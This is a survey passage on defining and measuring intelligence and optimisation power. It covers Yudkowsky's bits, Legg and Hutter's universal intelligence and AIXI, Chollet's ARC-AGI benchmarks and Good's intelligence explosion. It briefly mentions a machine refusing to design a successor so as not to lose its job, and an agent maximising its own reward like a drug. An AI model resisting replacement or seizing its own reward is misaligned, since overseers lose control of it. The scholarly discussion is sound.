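Legg objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's first post that the size of a target does not show how hard it is to hit. A hiker in fog can find the top of a single smooth hill by walking uphill, however large the hill is. Among a thousand hills, the same method will probably leave her on a minor one. Yet reaching the highest point scores the same number of bits in both cases if it takes up the same fraction of each map.

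Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, illustrated a similar objection with numbers. A program has to output 10 million bits, and in his first task no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings are acceptable (all zeros and all ones), which is one in 2^9,999,999, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second task the string has to be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings meet this requirement, so success scores less. If a single good song contained a million bits that could take any value without spoiling it, at least 2^1,000,000 strings would be acceptable and the score could not exceed 9 million. The first task therefore scores higher, even though a few lines of code can solve it and the second needs something like a composer.

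Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks trivial because a programmer sees the short solution at once and doesn't notice the work of finding it. He argued that someone who tried random strings and learned only whether each was right or wrong would find this "alternating-bits problem", as he called it, harder than the song. Ord's task actually accepts strings that repeat one digit, but there are exactly two strings of either kind, so Yudkowsky's mistake doesn't affect the score. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky's argument depends on the tester revealing so little, and that the repeated digits would again be much easier than the song if the tester graded each attempt instead of only marking it right or wrong.

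A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012), a post by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, gives a clearer example with two problems. In the first, a program receives two numbers, *x* and *z*, and has to find the *y* that makes *x* + *y* equal *z*. In the second, it receives a logical formula and has to find the true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. If each problem has one right answer among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, solving either counts as 100 bits of optimisation power, even though the first only requires subtraction and the commenter knew of no method for the second that was fast in every case.

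Adding bad options also raises the score. Suppose a program has to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, and prints 0. If it can print ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outputs and it scores 33 bits. If it can print twenty digits, the same 0 scores 66 bits. A modest goal limits the score. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then encloses a star to power its checks that the coin is gone.

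Yudkowsky's general defence was that people should distinguish between the difficulty of a problem, the power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used. Legg answered that Yudkowsky had introduced bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and that a very simple algorithm on very modest hardware could get an enormous score. Legg was right about the score, but Yudkowsky never equated intelligence with bits in one domain, and a program that prints only zeros would fail on breadth. Yudkowsky's defence therefore relies on breadth and efficiency to distinguish a mind from a very simple algorithm, and he had no formula for breadth. Ord asked for a worked example of intelligence, as opposed to power, and asked which domains it would cover, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out covering all of them.

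### Hanson's production function

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's formula for efficiency "makes little sense". He proposed instead a production function, which economists use to describe how much output each combination of inputs produces. For a bakery, it would give the number of loaves for any number of ovens, bakers and sacks of flour. A second oven might double the output, or add nothing if there is only one baker, so no single figure for loaves per oven describes the bakery.

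Yudkowsky gave an example that shows a problem with his own ratio. One mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion, but he suspected that the second mind was better designed. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a mind that only guessed, making and checking one guess per operation, would expect about 40 bits from a trillion operations and only about 41 from two trillion. Blind guessing could therefore explain the first mind's result, but almost certainly not the second's. Each extra bit takes a guesser twice as many tries, so bits do not grow in proportion to operations, and the ratio is a fair comparison only between minds that use the same number of operations.

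Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to them. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Two minds would then have no ranking if one did better with few resources and the other did better with many. One commenter doubted that a person with ten times the memory would work even slightly better, and thought the extra information might overwhelm them.

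He did not think economics had a ready answer, though. Economists use market prices to compare unlike inputs, but he complained that this leaves the valuing to hedge funds, so a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid valuations. Prices inside a mind are also hard to interpret. If a mind trades processor time for memory at a certain rate, an outsider can't tell whether the rate reflects what the two are worth or shows that the mind uses one of them badly. Information is awkward to value as an output, since a second copy of an essay adds almost nothing to the value of the first. And data on what employers pay for a high IQ cover only the differences between humans, so they can't be used to price the difference between a human and a chimpanzee.

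The two proposals are more compatible than they appear in the debate. Hanson was willing to count output in bits for the sake of argument, but he objected to dividing it by the resources used. A curve showing how many bits a mind achieves at each budget would use Yudkowsky's unit without his ratio. It would still require a way to combine memory, time and money into one budget.

### Intelligence, wealth and power

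Hanson also asked what separates this kind of intelligence from wealth and power, since both help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky again relied on efficiency. When a commenter objected that cutting off a man's limbs would make him less intelligent by this definition, Yudkowsky answered that it would make him less powerful, and that if he could still bend the world to his wishes, he must be very intelligent.

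The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into the same problem years later. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), he recalls that when he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, he was asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that, by that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argued that such people are powerful because they have the authority to make huge numbers of people work with them. He also argued that developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks does not correlate strongly with power.

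Patel's definition leaves out efficiency, so his objection does not apply directly to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's definition would count Stalin's army, police and party as resources he used. But nobody has a common measure for a police force and a trillion computer operations, which is the same difficulty that Hanson's bakery raises.

Knowledge is even harder to account for. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous, abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, although all he has gained is one piece of knowledge. If the password counts as a resource, then presumably so does all the physics Einstein learned, and dividing by it would remove much of what made him capable. Measuring performance across many domains only partly solves the problem, because the password helps wherever money does, and money helps in a great many domains.

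### Choosing a baseline

The cyclist's routes can be counted, but most real outcomes vary continuously. One reader asked Yudkowsky how he would choose a measure, a rule for how large each set of outcomes is. The choice affects the score. Suppose a dart lands 1 cm from the centre of a board with a radius of 20 cm. Only 1/400 of the board's area is at least as close to the centre, which gives 8.6 bits. But if the measure is distance from the centre, the fraction is 1/20 and the score is 4.3 bits.

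Yudkowsky wanted the measure to describe how likely each outcome would be if no optimiser were around. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) builds the definition around this idea. It starts from a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The score depends on the default probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, so a score of 2 bits means that this probability was one in four. The dart's score is therefore fixed once someone specifies how darts land when nobody aims them. This definition also prevents anyone from inflating a score by adding options that would never have occurred.

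The difficulty is now choosing the default. A commenter on MacDermott's post considered a person with two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more, although both are equally easy to press. The right default might help, since a taco is less likely in a desert than in Berkeley, so getting one in the desert should score more. But choosing that default requires already knowing which things are hard to get in which places, which the commenter called "the entire problem".

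### Ranks and values

Armstrong objected in 2012 that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find rather than how good it is. An AI whose plan is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's, but only slightly better, "is not one to fear". Someone replied that this is a fact about the problem, since no amount of extra searching will gain much if half of all solutions already achieve 99% of what is possible. Armstrong suggested measuring how far a system moves the world from the status quo. This would register large effects that the ranking misses, but it would also give a high score to an asteroid, which isn't steering towards anything.

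Leaving out values causes a more serious problem when results are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and the agent values them at 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits (log₂ of 3/2). An action with an even chance of the best or the worst scores 0.79 bits on average (half of log₂ 3, plus half of 0). The gamble scores higher, but its average value is 2 while the safe action is worth 3, so an agent that maximised bits would choose against its own preferences.

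MacDermott tried to bring values into the formula but did not find a satisfactory way. Since the values have no fixed scale, he measured each from the worst outcome, but the score then depended on how bad the worst outcome was, even if that outcome could never happen. Later in 2023 he listed the properties such a measure should have, and proved that any measure with the six main ones is just the agent's expected utility on a particular scale. Anyone who wants a measure of optimisation distinct from expected utility therefore has to give up one of those six properties.

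### Optimisation as recovery from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system without using improbability. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result after that kind of interference. Similarly, if somebody removes a wall overnight from a house under construction, the builders put it back.

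This removes two of the difficulties with measuring optimisation in bits. An observer does not have to know anyone's preference ordering or imagine what would have happened without the optimiser. The observer also does not have to say which part of the system is the agent, which suits a tree, since it can't be divided into a part that does the growing and a part that is grown.

The disadvantage is that the definition includes very simple things. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system, because it gets there even if someone nudges it. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could also lift it over a barrier, so the system with the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance than the ball and valley alone. *Defining optimization*, a research wiki entry, also accepts simple cases like the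 ball, but lists a cap on a water bottle as a difficult one. The cap keeps the water in a small region that it would otherwise leave, yet hardly anyone would call the cap an optimiser. According to the entry, no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted yet.

Work from 2026 has returned to quantitative measures. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) is the closest to Yudkowsky's measure in bits. It measures how much a system raises the probability of futures that are valid under the domain's constraints but would be unlikely if the system were passive. Its central result is that neither randomness nor strong physical action is enough for a high score, which would help to separate intelligence from brute force.

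Other proposals replace "resources" with something more specific. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) measures how efficiently a system turns irreversible information processing into physical work towards its goal. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares the number of independent outputs a system can produce with the length of the system's description. A table of stored answers scores badly on this measure because every new answer needs another entry.

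*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive environments, counts the actions a system takes to solve an environment it has never seen. It calls using one number to stand for data, time, computing and risk an "opinionated decision". The benchmark provides the runnable test that Yudkowsky gave up on, but does so by measuring systems against human performance, which he had wanted to avoid. All three measures make efficiency precise, but each counts something different, so the same system could do well on one and badly on another.

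### Whether language models are optimisers

Suppose a language model writes one short program for a user and stops. The program is 200 characters long, and each character is one of 64 symbols, so there are 2¹²⁰⁰ possible strings. The user cares only whether the program passes her tests. Even if 2²⁰⁰ of the strings would pass, a success scores 1,000 bits, because a random string would pass with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Random typing would almost certainly not produce a passing program in the lifetime of the universe.

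A search engine that fetched the same program from storage would also score 1,000 bits. The score is good evidence that something optimised the program, but it does not show whether that was the model, the process that trained the model, or the programmers whose code was in the training data. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* would distinguish the model from the search engine if the model can produce many different programs from one fixed set of weights while the search engine has to store each one separately.

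By Flint's standard, the model on its own is probably not an optimising system. He gives a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass as an example of an AI system that isn't one, and a language model predicting its next word is much the same. Training, however, adjusts a network's weights little by little to reduce its errors, as the square-root program adjusts its guess. If someone altered some of the weights halfway through, further training would usually repair much of the damage. So the training process can be an optimiser even if the trained model is not, and Yudkowsky's warning against confusing Deep Blue with its programmers applies here too.

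The answer changes when the model can act on its results. A coding agent is a language model that can run its program, read the error messages, edit the code and try again. If someone deletes one of its files, a capable agent will often notice and rewrite it, much as the builders replace their wall. The agent also meets the condition Yudkowsky gave Legg: an optimiser should squeeze the future into a particular region from a range of starting points. An onlooker may be fairly sure that the tests will eventually pass without knowing which edits the agent will make. In this sense, the agent is a far broader optimiser than Deep Blue.

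The agent's target comes largely from the user's request and changes with it. Flint calls this retargetability, and a ball in a valley has almost none of it. Whether a model also has preferences that persist across requests is an empirical question. By Yudkowsky's rule, an observer should assume such preferences only if they help predict what the model does.

A model's efficiency depends on whether we count the resources used to train it. Producing a single answer takes few resources, but training takes an enormous amount. Nobody judging a graduate student's efficiency counts the billions of years of evolution that shaped her brain, though it might seem fair to count her years at school. Training a model resembles both evolution and schooling, and Yudkowsky's definition gives no rule for separating the two. *ARC-AGI-3* avoids the question by counting only the actions a system takes after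 it enters a new environment, so two systems can get the same score after vastly different amounts of practice.

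## Formal measures of intelligence over all environments

Yudkowsky's definition had no formula for breadth, and its formula for efficiency was disputed. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gave a formula for breadth and deliberately left out efficiency.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, thought the essential part of intelligence was judgement, or good sense. Another psychologist called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Edwin Boring said it was whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter drew their own definition from three features that kept recurring in these. An agent shows intelligence in dealing with an environment, its intelligence helps it succeed at some goal,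 and it has to cope with different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The sentence doesn't mention learning, reasoning or understanding, because an agent that lacked any of these would do worse in some environments. Legg and Hutter regarded intelligence as the effect of such capacities, which might include some that humans don't have.

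Legg and Hutter also left out any mention of limited resources, which several AI researchers had included in their definitions. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as making the best use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter thought this condition was "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that it is superfluous if every real machine has limited resources, and wrong if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computing, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that nobody would think a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

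### The formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into mathematics using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent guesses the number of heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

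The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far |
| E | All the environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
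| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |

A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. For most purposes, one can think of this machine as a programming language.

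Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. The formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume equal weights, do not apply. Legg and Hutter justified giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an IQ test.

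*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number sequence example seems to be weak support for that appeal. It shows that people who write IQ tests prefer simple patterns, which is not evidence that simple environments are more common or matter more.

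The weights have a large effect. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024.

| | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Universal intelligence | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.088 | 0.85 |

Agent A scores higher overall, although B is perfect in the complex environment and A is nearly useless there. A's reward lead of 0.2 in the simple environment is worth 0.025 after weighting, while B's lead of 0.9 in the complex one is worth less than 0.001. Complex environments can still matter if there are enough of them. With a hundred like this one, and the same rewards in each, B would score 0.185 and A would score 0.122.

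A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter described a very intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They still weighted environments by complexity because they wanted to reward agents for expecting simple explanations, and an explanation has to cover the whole environment.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. An agent that merely records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. It would still fail on a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward each turn, climbing brings none, and sliding down brings a large one. Over two turns, climbing and then sliding brings more than five times as much reward as resting, but only an agent that looks two rewards ahead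 can take this into account. Legg and Hutter showed that such an agent generally scores higher still.

### AIXI

AIXI, an agent Hutter first described in 2000, has the highest possible score. It treats each computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, initially weighted by 2^(−K). It then lowers the weight of hypotheses that predict its experience poorly and drops any that its experience contradicts. Before each action, it considers every possible sequence of future actions and results, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the remaining hypotheses.

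Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons and has only two hypotheses. The first, which takes 3 bits to describe, is that the left button always gives a reward. The second, which takes 5 bits, is that the right button always does. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI treats the first as four times as likely and presses the left button. If it gets no reward, it drops the first hypothesis and presses the right button.

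By definition, AIXI is the most intelligent agent under this measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

### An approximate test

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Finding the shortest program that simulates an environment would require running every shorter program to rule it out. Some of those programs never stop, and there is no general method for identifying which ones.

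Legg and Hutter replied that the standard definition of a random sequence has the same problem. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so statisticians use a collection of tests instead. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter concluded that researchers should keep the ideal definition and improve the tests. This is a good reply to the objection that an uncomputable definition is meaningless, but it does not show whether a usable test exists.

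Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, approximated the measure with a test they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Shorter programs automatically get more weight, because each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

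Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, and an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how valuable each action is in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a scaled-down approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It learned slowly and did not rank first in shorter trials, but giving it more time to plan raised its score.

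The result suggests that the formula behaves reasonably, although the researchers could compare it only with what they already believed about a few small programs. It is less clear how people would score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would do much better than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain specialises in processing human senses. Legg and Veness mention a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspected that the test's environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. If an average over all computable environments gave similar results, it would be a poor guide to the abilities most people want from an AGI.

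### The choice of reference machine

Environments with short programs count for more, and program length depends on the reference machine. Environments that are easy to describe with lists have short programs on a machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, while environments with logical rules have short programs on one that resembles Prolog, a language built around logic.

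Switching to another machine changes any Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. A difference of 20 bits hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. If another machine reversed the complexities in the toy case, so that the first environment took 10 bits and the second took 3, agent B would win by 0.126 to 0.013.

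Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness got similar results when they made minor changes to their machine, such as using more symbols, but acknowledged that a single machine was only one data point.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can greatly affect how AIXI behaves. Some reference machines give a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed rule and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI will then follow the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and while it does, it can't discover that breaking the rule would be harmless. If the rule is to predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI will get a third of the digits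 right, whereas random guessing would get about half right.

It follows that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter also undermined a separate argument for AIXI. Hutter, who invented AIXI, had proved in 2002 that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. He and Leike showed that the same is true of every agent, because for each one there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does. They concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory".

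Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness that would exclude them and allow ordinary programming languages. If we require a short translation to some agreed machine, we still have to choose that machine. Legg and Veness thought that anyone using a complicated reference machine should make it resemble the real world. This is sensible advice, but following it requires judging which worlds matter, a question that Yudkowsky's reply to the no-free-lunch theorems also left open.

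### Limited resources

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) sought a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised. His "pragmatic general intelligence" measures how well an agent achieves goals, given chosen probabilities for the goals and environments it might face. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" also adjusts for the computing resources the agent uses. If two systems plan deliveries equally well but one needs a hundred times as much computation, they score the same on the first measure, but the less efficient system scores lower on the second. Goertzel also proposed a measure of how general a system is, to distinguish general AI from narrow AI.

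Legg and Hutter had already considered an extremely wasteful machine that finds all its answers in an impossibly large table. They wrote that they "simply do not care" how such a machine works if it succeeds in a huge range of environments. This is a reasonable position for someone worried about what a machine could do, since the amount of computation behind a dangerous plan doesn't make it safer. But limiting computation is most of the problem for someone trying to build the machine. Goertzel takes computation into account, but somebody has to choose the probabilities, and adjusting for resources raises the difficulties that Hanson found in Yudkowsky's ratio.

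### Rewards from outside and agents outside the world

Legg and Hutter used rewards because a tester can't assume that an agent understands language, and people train animals with food for the same reason. They admitted that the universe doesn't give out rewards, and that the pain of touching something hot arises inside a person. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compared to taking drugs. They thought a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observed the environment and issued rewards, but for simplicity they made that system part of the environment.

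This makes it hard to assess an agent with goals of its own. A gifted chess player who doesn't care about the points might lose every game on purpose and score very low, even though she is achieving what she wants. Yudkowsky's measure would judge her by her own preference ordering instead.

AIXI is also not part of the world it models. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, pointed out that earlier work treats the agent as separate from its environment, with its computation happening elsewhere. A real robot's arm could damage the computer that controls it. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. In Leike and Hutter's version, an environment can stop sending signals, which could represent the agent's death, but AIXI still cannot represent damage that changes how it chooses its actions.

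The separation is harmless in a simulated game where the agent can't reach its own hardware. It is a more serious defect in a model of a powerful machine acting in the real world, and MIRI later studied the problem in its work on idealised agents.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill through built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it has already encountered. If one person needs ten games to reach a given standard at a new card game and another needs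 a thousand, the first has learned more efficiently, unless she already knew a very similar game.

Universal intelligence also somewhat favours fast learners, because slow learners may miss rewards while they learn. But it gives full credit for built-in knowledge. An agent built with solutions to a vast number of simple environments would score well without learning anything, whereas Chollet's measure would count those solutions against the agent. His full formula cannot be computed either, because it measures priors and experience by the lengths of shortest programs.

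Chollet devised a series of tests, ARC-AGI, as a practical substitute. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. In ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the system plays unfamiliar games without being given rules, instructions or a goal. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rest by trial and error (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares how many actions the system takes on each level with how many people take when playing for the first time. A score of 100% means that the system matched or beat this human baseline on every level of every game.

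The best score that ARC Prize had verified rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", software that also preserves its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores of newer models as of December:

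| Model | Standard set-up | With a provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The set-up had already made a large difference to older models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent is whatever turns the history so far into the next action. A model with its notes and the same model with its full reasoning are therefore two different agents, so their scores can differ and both be right.

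Smaller systems have also done well on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a public leaderboard score of 75.56% from a system that ran a freely available model on one graphics processor for nine hours, without internet access. The system tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions, and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. Frieder found that no single component explained the result.

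These scores show that AI systems can learn the rules of unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people. The test leaves out the experience a model gained in training, so it does not apply Chollet's full measure. ARC Prize has not treated a score of 100% as proof of AGI. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require creating new ideas. A new test is consistent with ARC Prize's definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire, because the games are only a sample of those skills. A system can pass every available test without being generally intelligent, just as a sequence can pass every available test for randomness without being random.

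### Why a formula did not lead to a machine

Once someone has chosen a reference machine, every agent has exactly one level of universal intelligence, so the definition is precise. It is less satisfactory as a specification, because an engineer can't calculate a design's score, only estimate it by sampling. Even a perfect estimate would not help much with building the agent.

AIXI is an ideal, like the perfect chess player, which considers every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks a move that leads to the best result it can force. That player is easy to define, but no computer could search all the continuations, so Deep Blue's designers had to find ways to search far fewer of them and judge unfinished positions. Goertzel points out that a very short program would be enough to make a nearly optimal agent, given near-infinite computing resources. The method is hopeless with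 ordinary resources because there are too many strings to try. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 80 billion years to try them all.

The theory influenced some attempts to build AGI, including MC-AIXI. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) also describes a proposed design as partly driven by formal definitions of intelligence. But builders most needed a way to find good hypotheses and plans without checking them all, and Legg and Hutter had deliberately left the amount of computation an agent needs out of their definition.

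Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper also discussed Matt Mahoney's proposal to test machines by how well they compress text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. The best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can use their knowledge of the world, needed about 1. Legg and Hutter accepted that a program that compressed dialogue extremely well could pass the Turing test, but doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. Text prediction became the basis of today's language models.

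## Capacity for self-improvement as part of the definition

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent by the rewards it collects and does not account for changes the agent might make to itself. Many early AI safety writers thought the most important thing a general intelligence could do was build a better one. They took this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

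Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

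Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so it follows that his machine can design machines, which Deep Blue could not do. The step to an intelligence explosion needs more support. Good compared his machine with any one person, but large teams design computers, so a machine could outperform each engineer individually and still be worse at design than the company that built it. The gains might also shrink. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, and each later gain is half the one before, the improvement levels off at about 21% above the first machine.

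Good considered a machine that refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, an idea from a science fiction story he had read. He replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the price. He gave no argument for that figure. His guess about the design was more accurate, as he expected a huge artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement and could handle ordinary language.

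### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky's seed AI had to understand and improve itself well enough to become ultraintelligent, but it did not have to start out that way. In his chapter on the levels of a mind, he contrasted this self-improvement with two earlier kinds of improvement, biological evolution and human culture.

He divided each process into an improver and the content it works on. In evolution, natural selection improves genes. In culture, human brains improve a stock of knowledge. The content can build on itself, as when one invention makes another possible, but the improver stays about as intelligent as before. He called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, changes to the content also make the improver more intelligent.

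Suppose an improver of constant ability finds ten improvements a year, or a hundred in ten years. If each year's discoveries instead make it 20% faster at finding the next ones, it finds about 260 in the same period, including more than fifty in the tenth year.

Eric Baum wrote to Yudkowsky in 2006 that he saw no real distinction between the two. He thought the top level of a mind might be very simple, such as an auctioneer that collects bids from many small programs and lets the highest bidder act. The auctioneer would contain no knowledge about the problems the programs solve. Designers could make the whole mind more powerful by adding better bidders, without ever changing the auctioneer. Baum also thought culture does more than add content. In his view, people discovered the axiomatic method and parts of our understanding of other minds, then passed them on through language, and these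 discoveries improved the core of human thinking.

Yudkowsky replied that the auctioneer was irrelevant because an AI can use its entire intelligence to improve any part of itself. On culture, he compared teaching to pulling levers on an enormous machine that nobody in the conversation built. Telling a person to try to falsify her theories may make her a better thinker, but carving the same words on a rock has no effect on the rock. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols, had picked up some parts of human culture but still could not do college-level work.

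People can't redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky challenged Baum to use thought alone to make his neurons run at 200 MHz instead of 200 Hz, or to give his mind a hundred times as much brain to run on. He admitted that this challenge sounded unfair but considered it valid. He expected deeper changes to bring more power, with changes to the brain's basic algorithms producing even larger gains than changes to its hardware.

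Baum seems to have been right about the distinction as Yudkowsky originally drew it. Someone who learns to read and do algebra gets better at producing new knowledge, so some of culture's gains do feed back to the improver. Yudkowsky replied that humans can improve how they think only within limits set by their brains, while an AI might be able to alter those limits. By 2006 he had also weakened his claim, from saying that a seed AI *is* a strongly self-improving process to saying that it should be possible to build some minds that are.

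### Whether a general intelligence must be able to improve itself

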